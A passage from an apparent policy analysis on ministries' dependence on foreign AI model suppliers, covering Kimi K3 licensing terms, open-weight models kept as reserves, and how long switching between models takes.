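Chinese suppliers present a similar risk. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Just Security points out that these companies' customers might never see the terms. A ministry that rents Kimi K3 from a European host could therefore still depend on the host's contract with Moonshot in Beijing.

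An imported open-weight model can be a useful reserve for a ministry that normally rents a better one, because a downloaded copy would still work after an order from either government. The ministry would have to download and test the model in advance, and keep enough processors to run it.

How quickly a ministry could switch depends on how deeply it has built the model into its systems. DoorDash told the House committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A ministry can find out how long it would need by turning off the main model for a day and trying to work with the reserve model.
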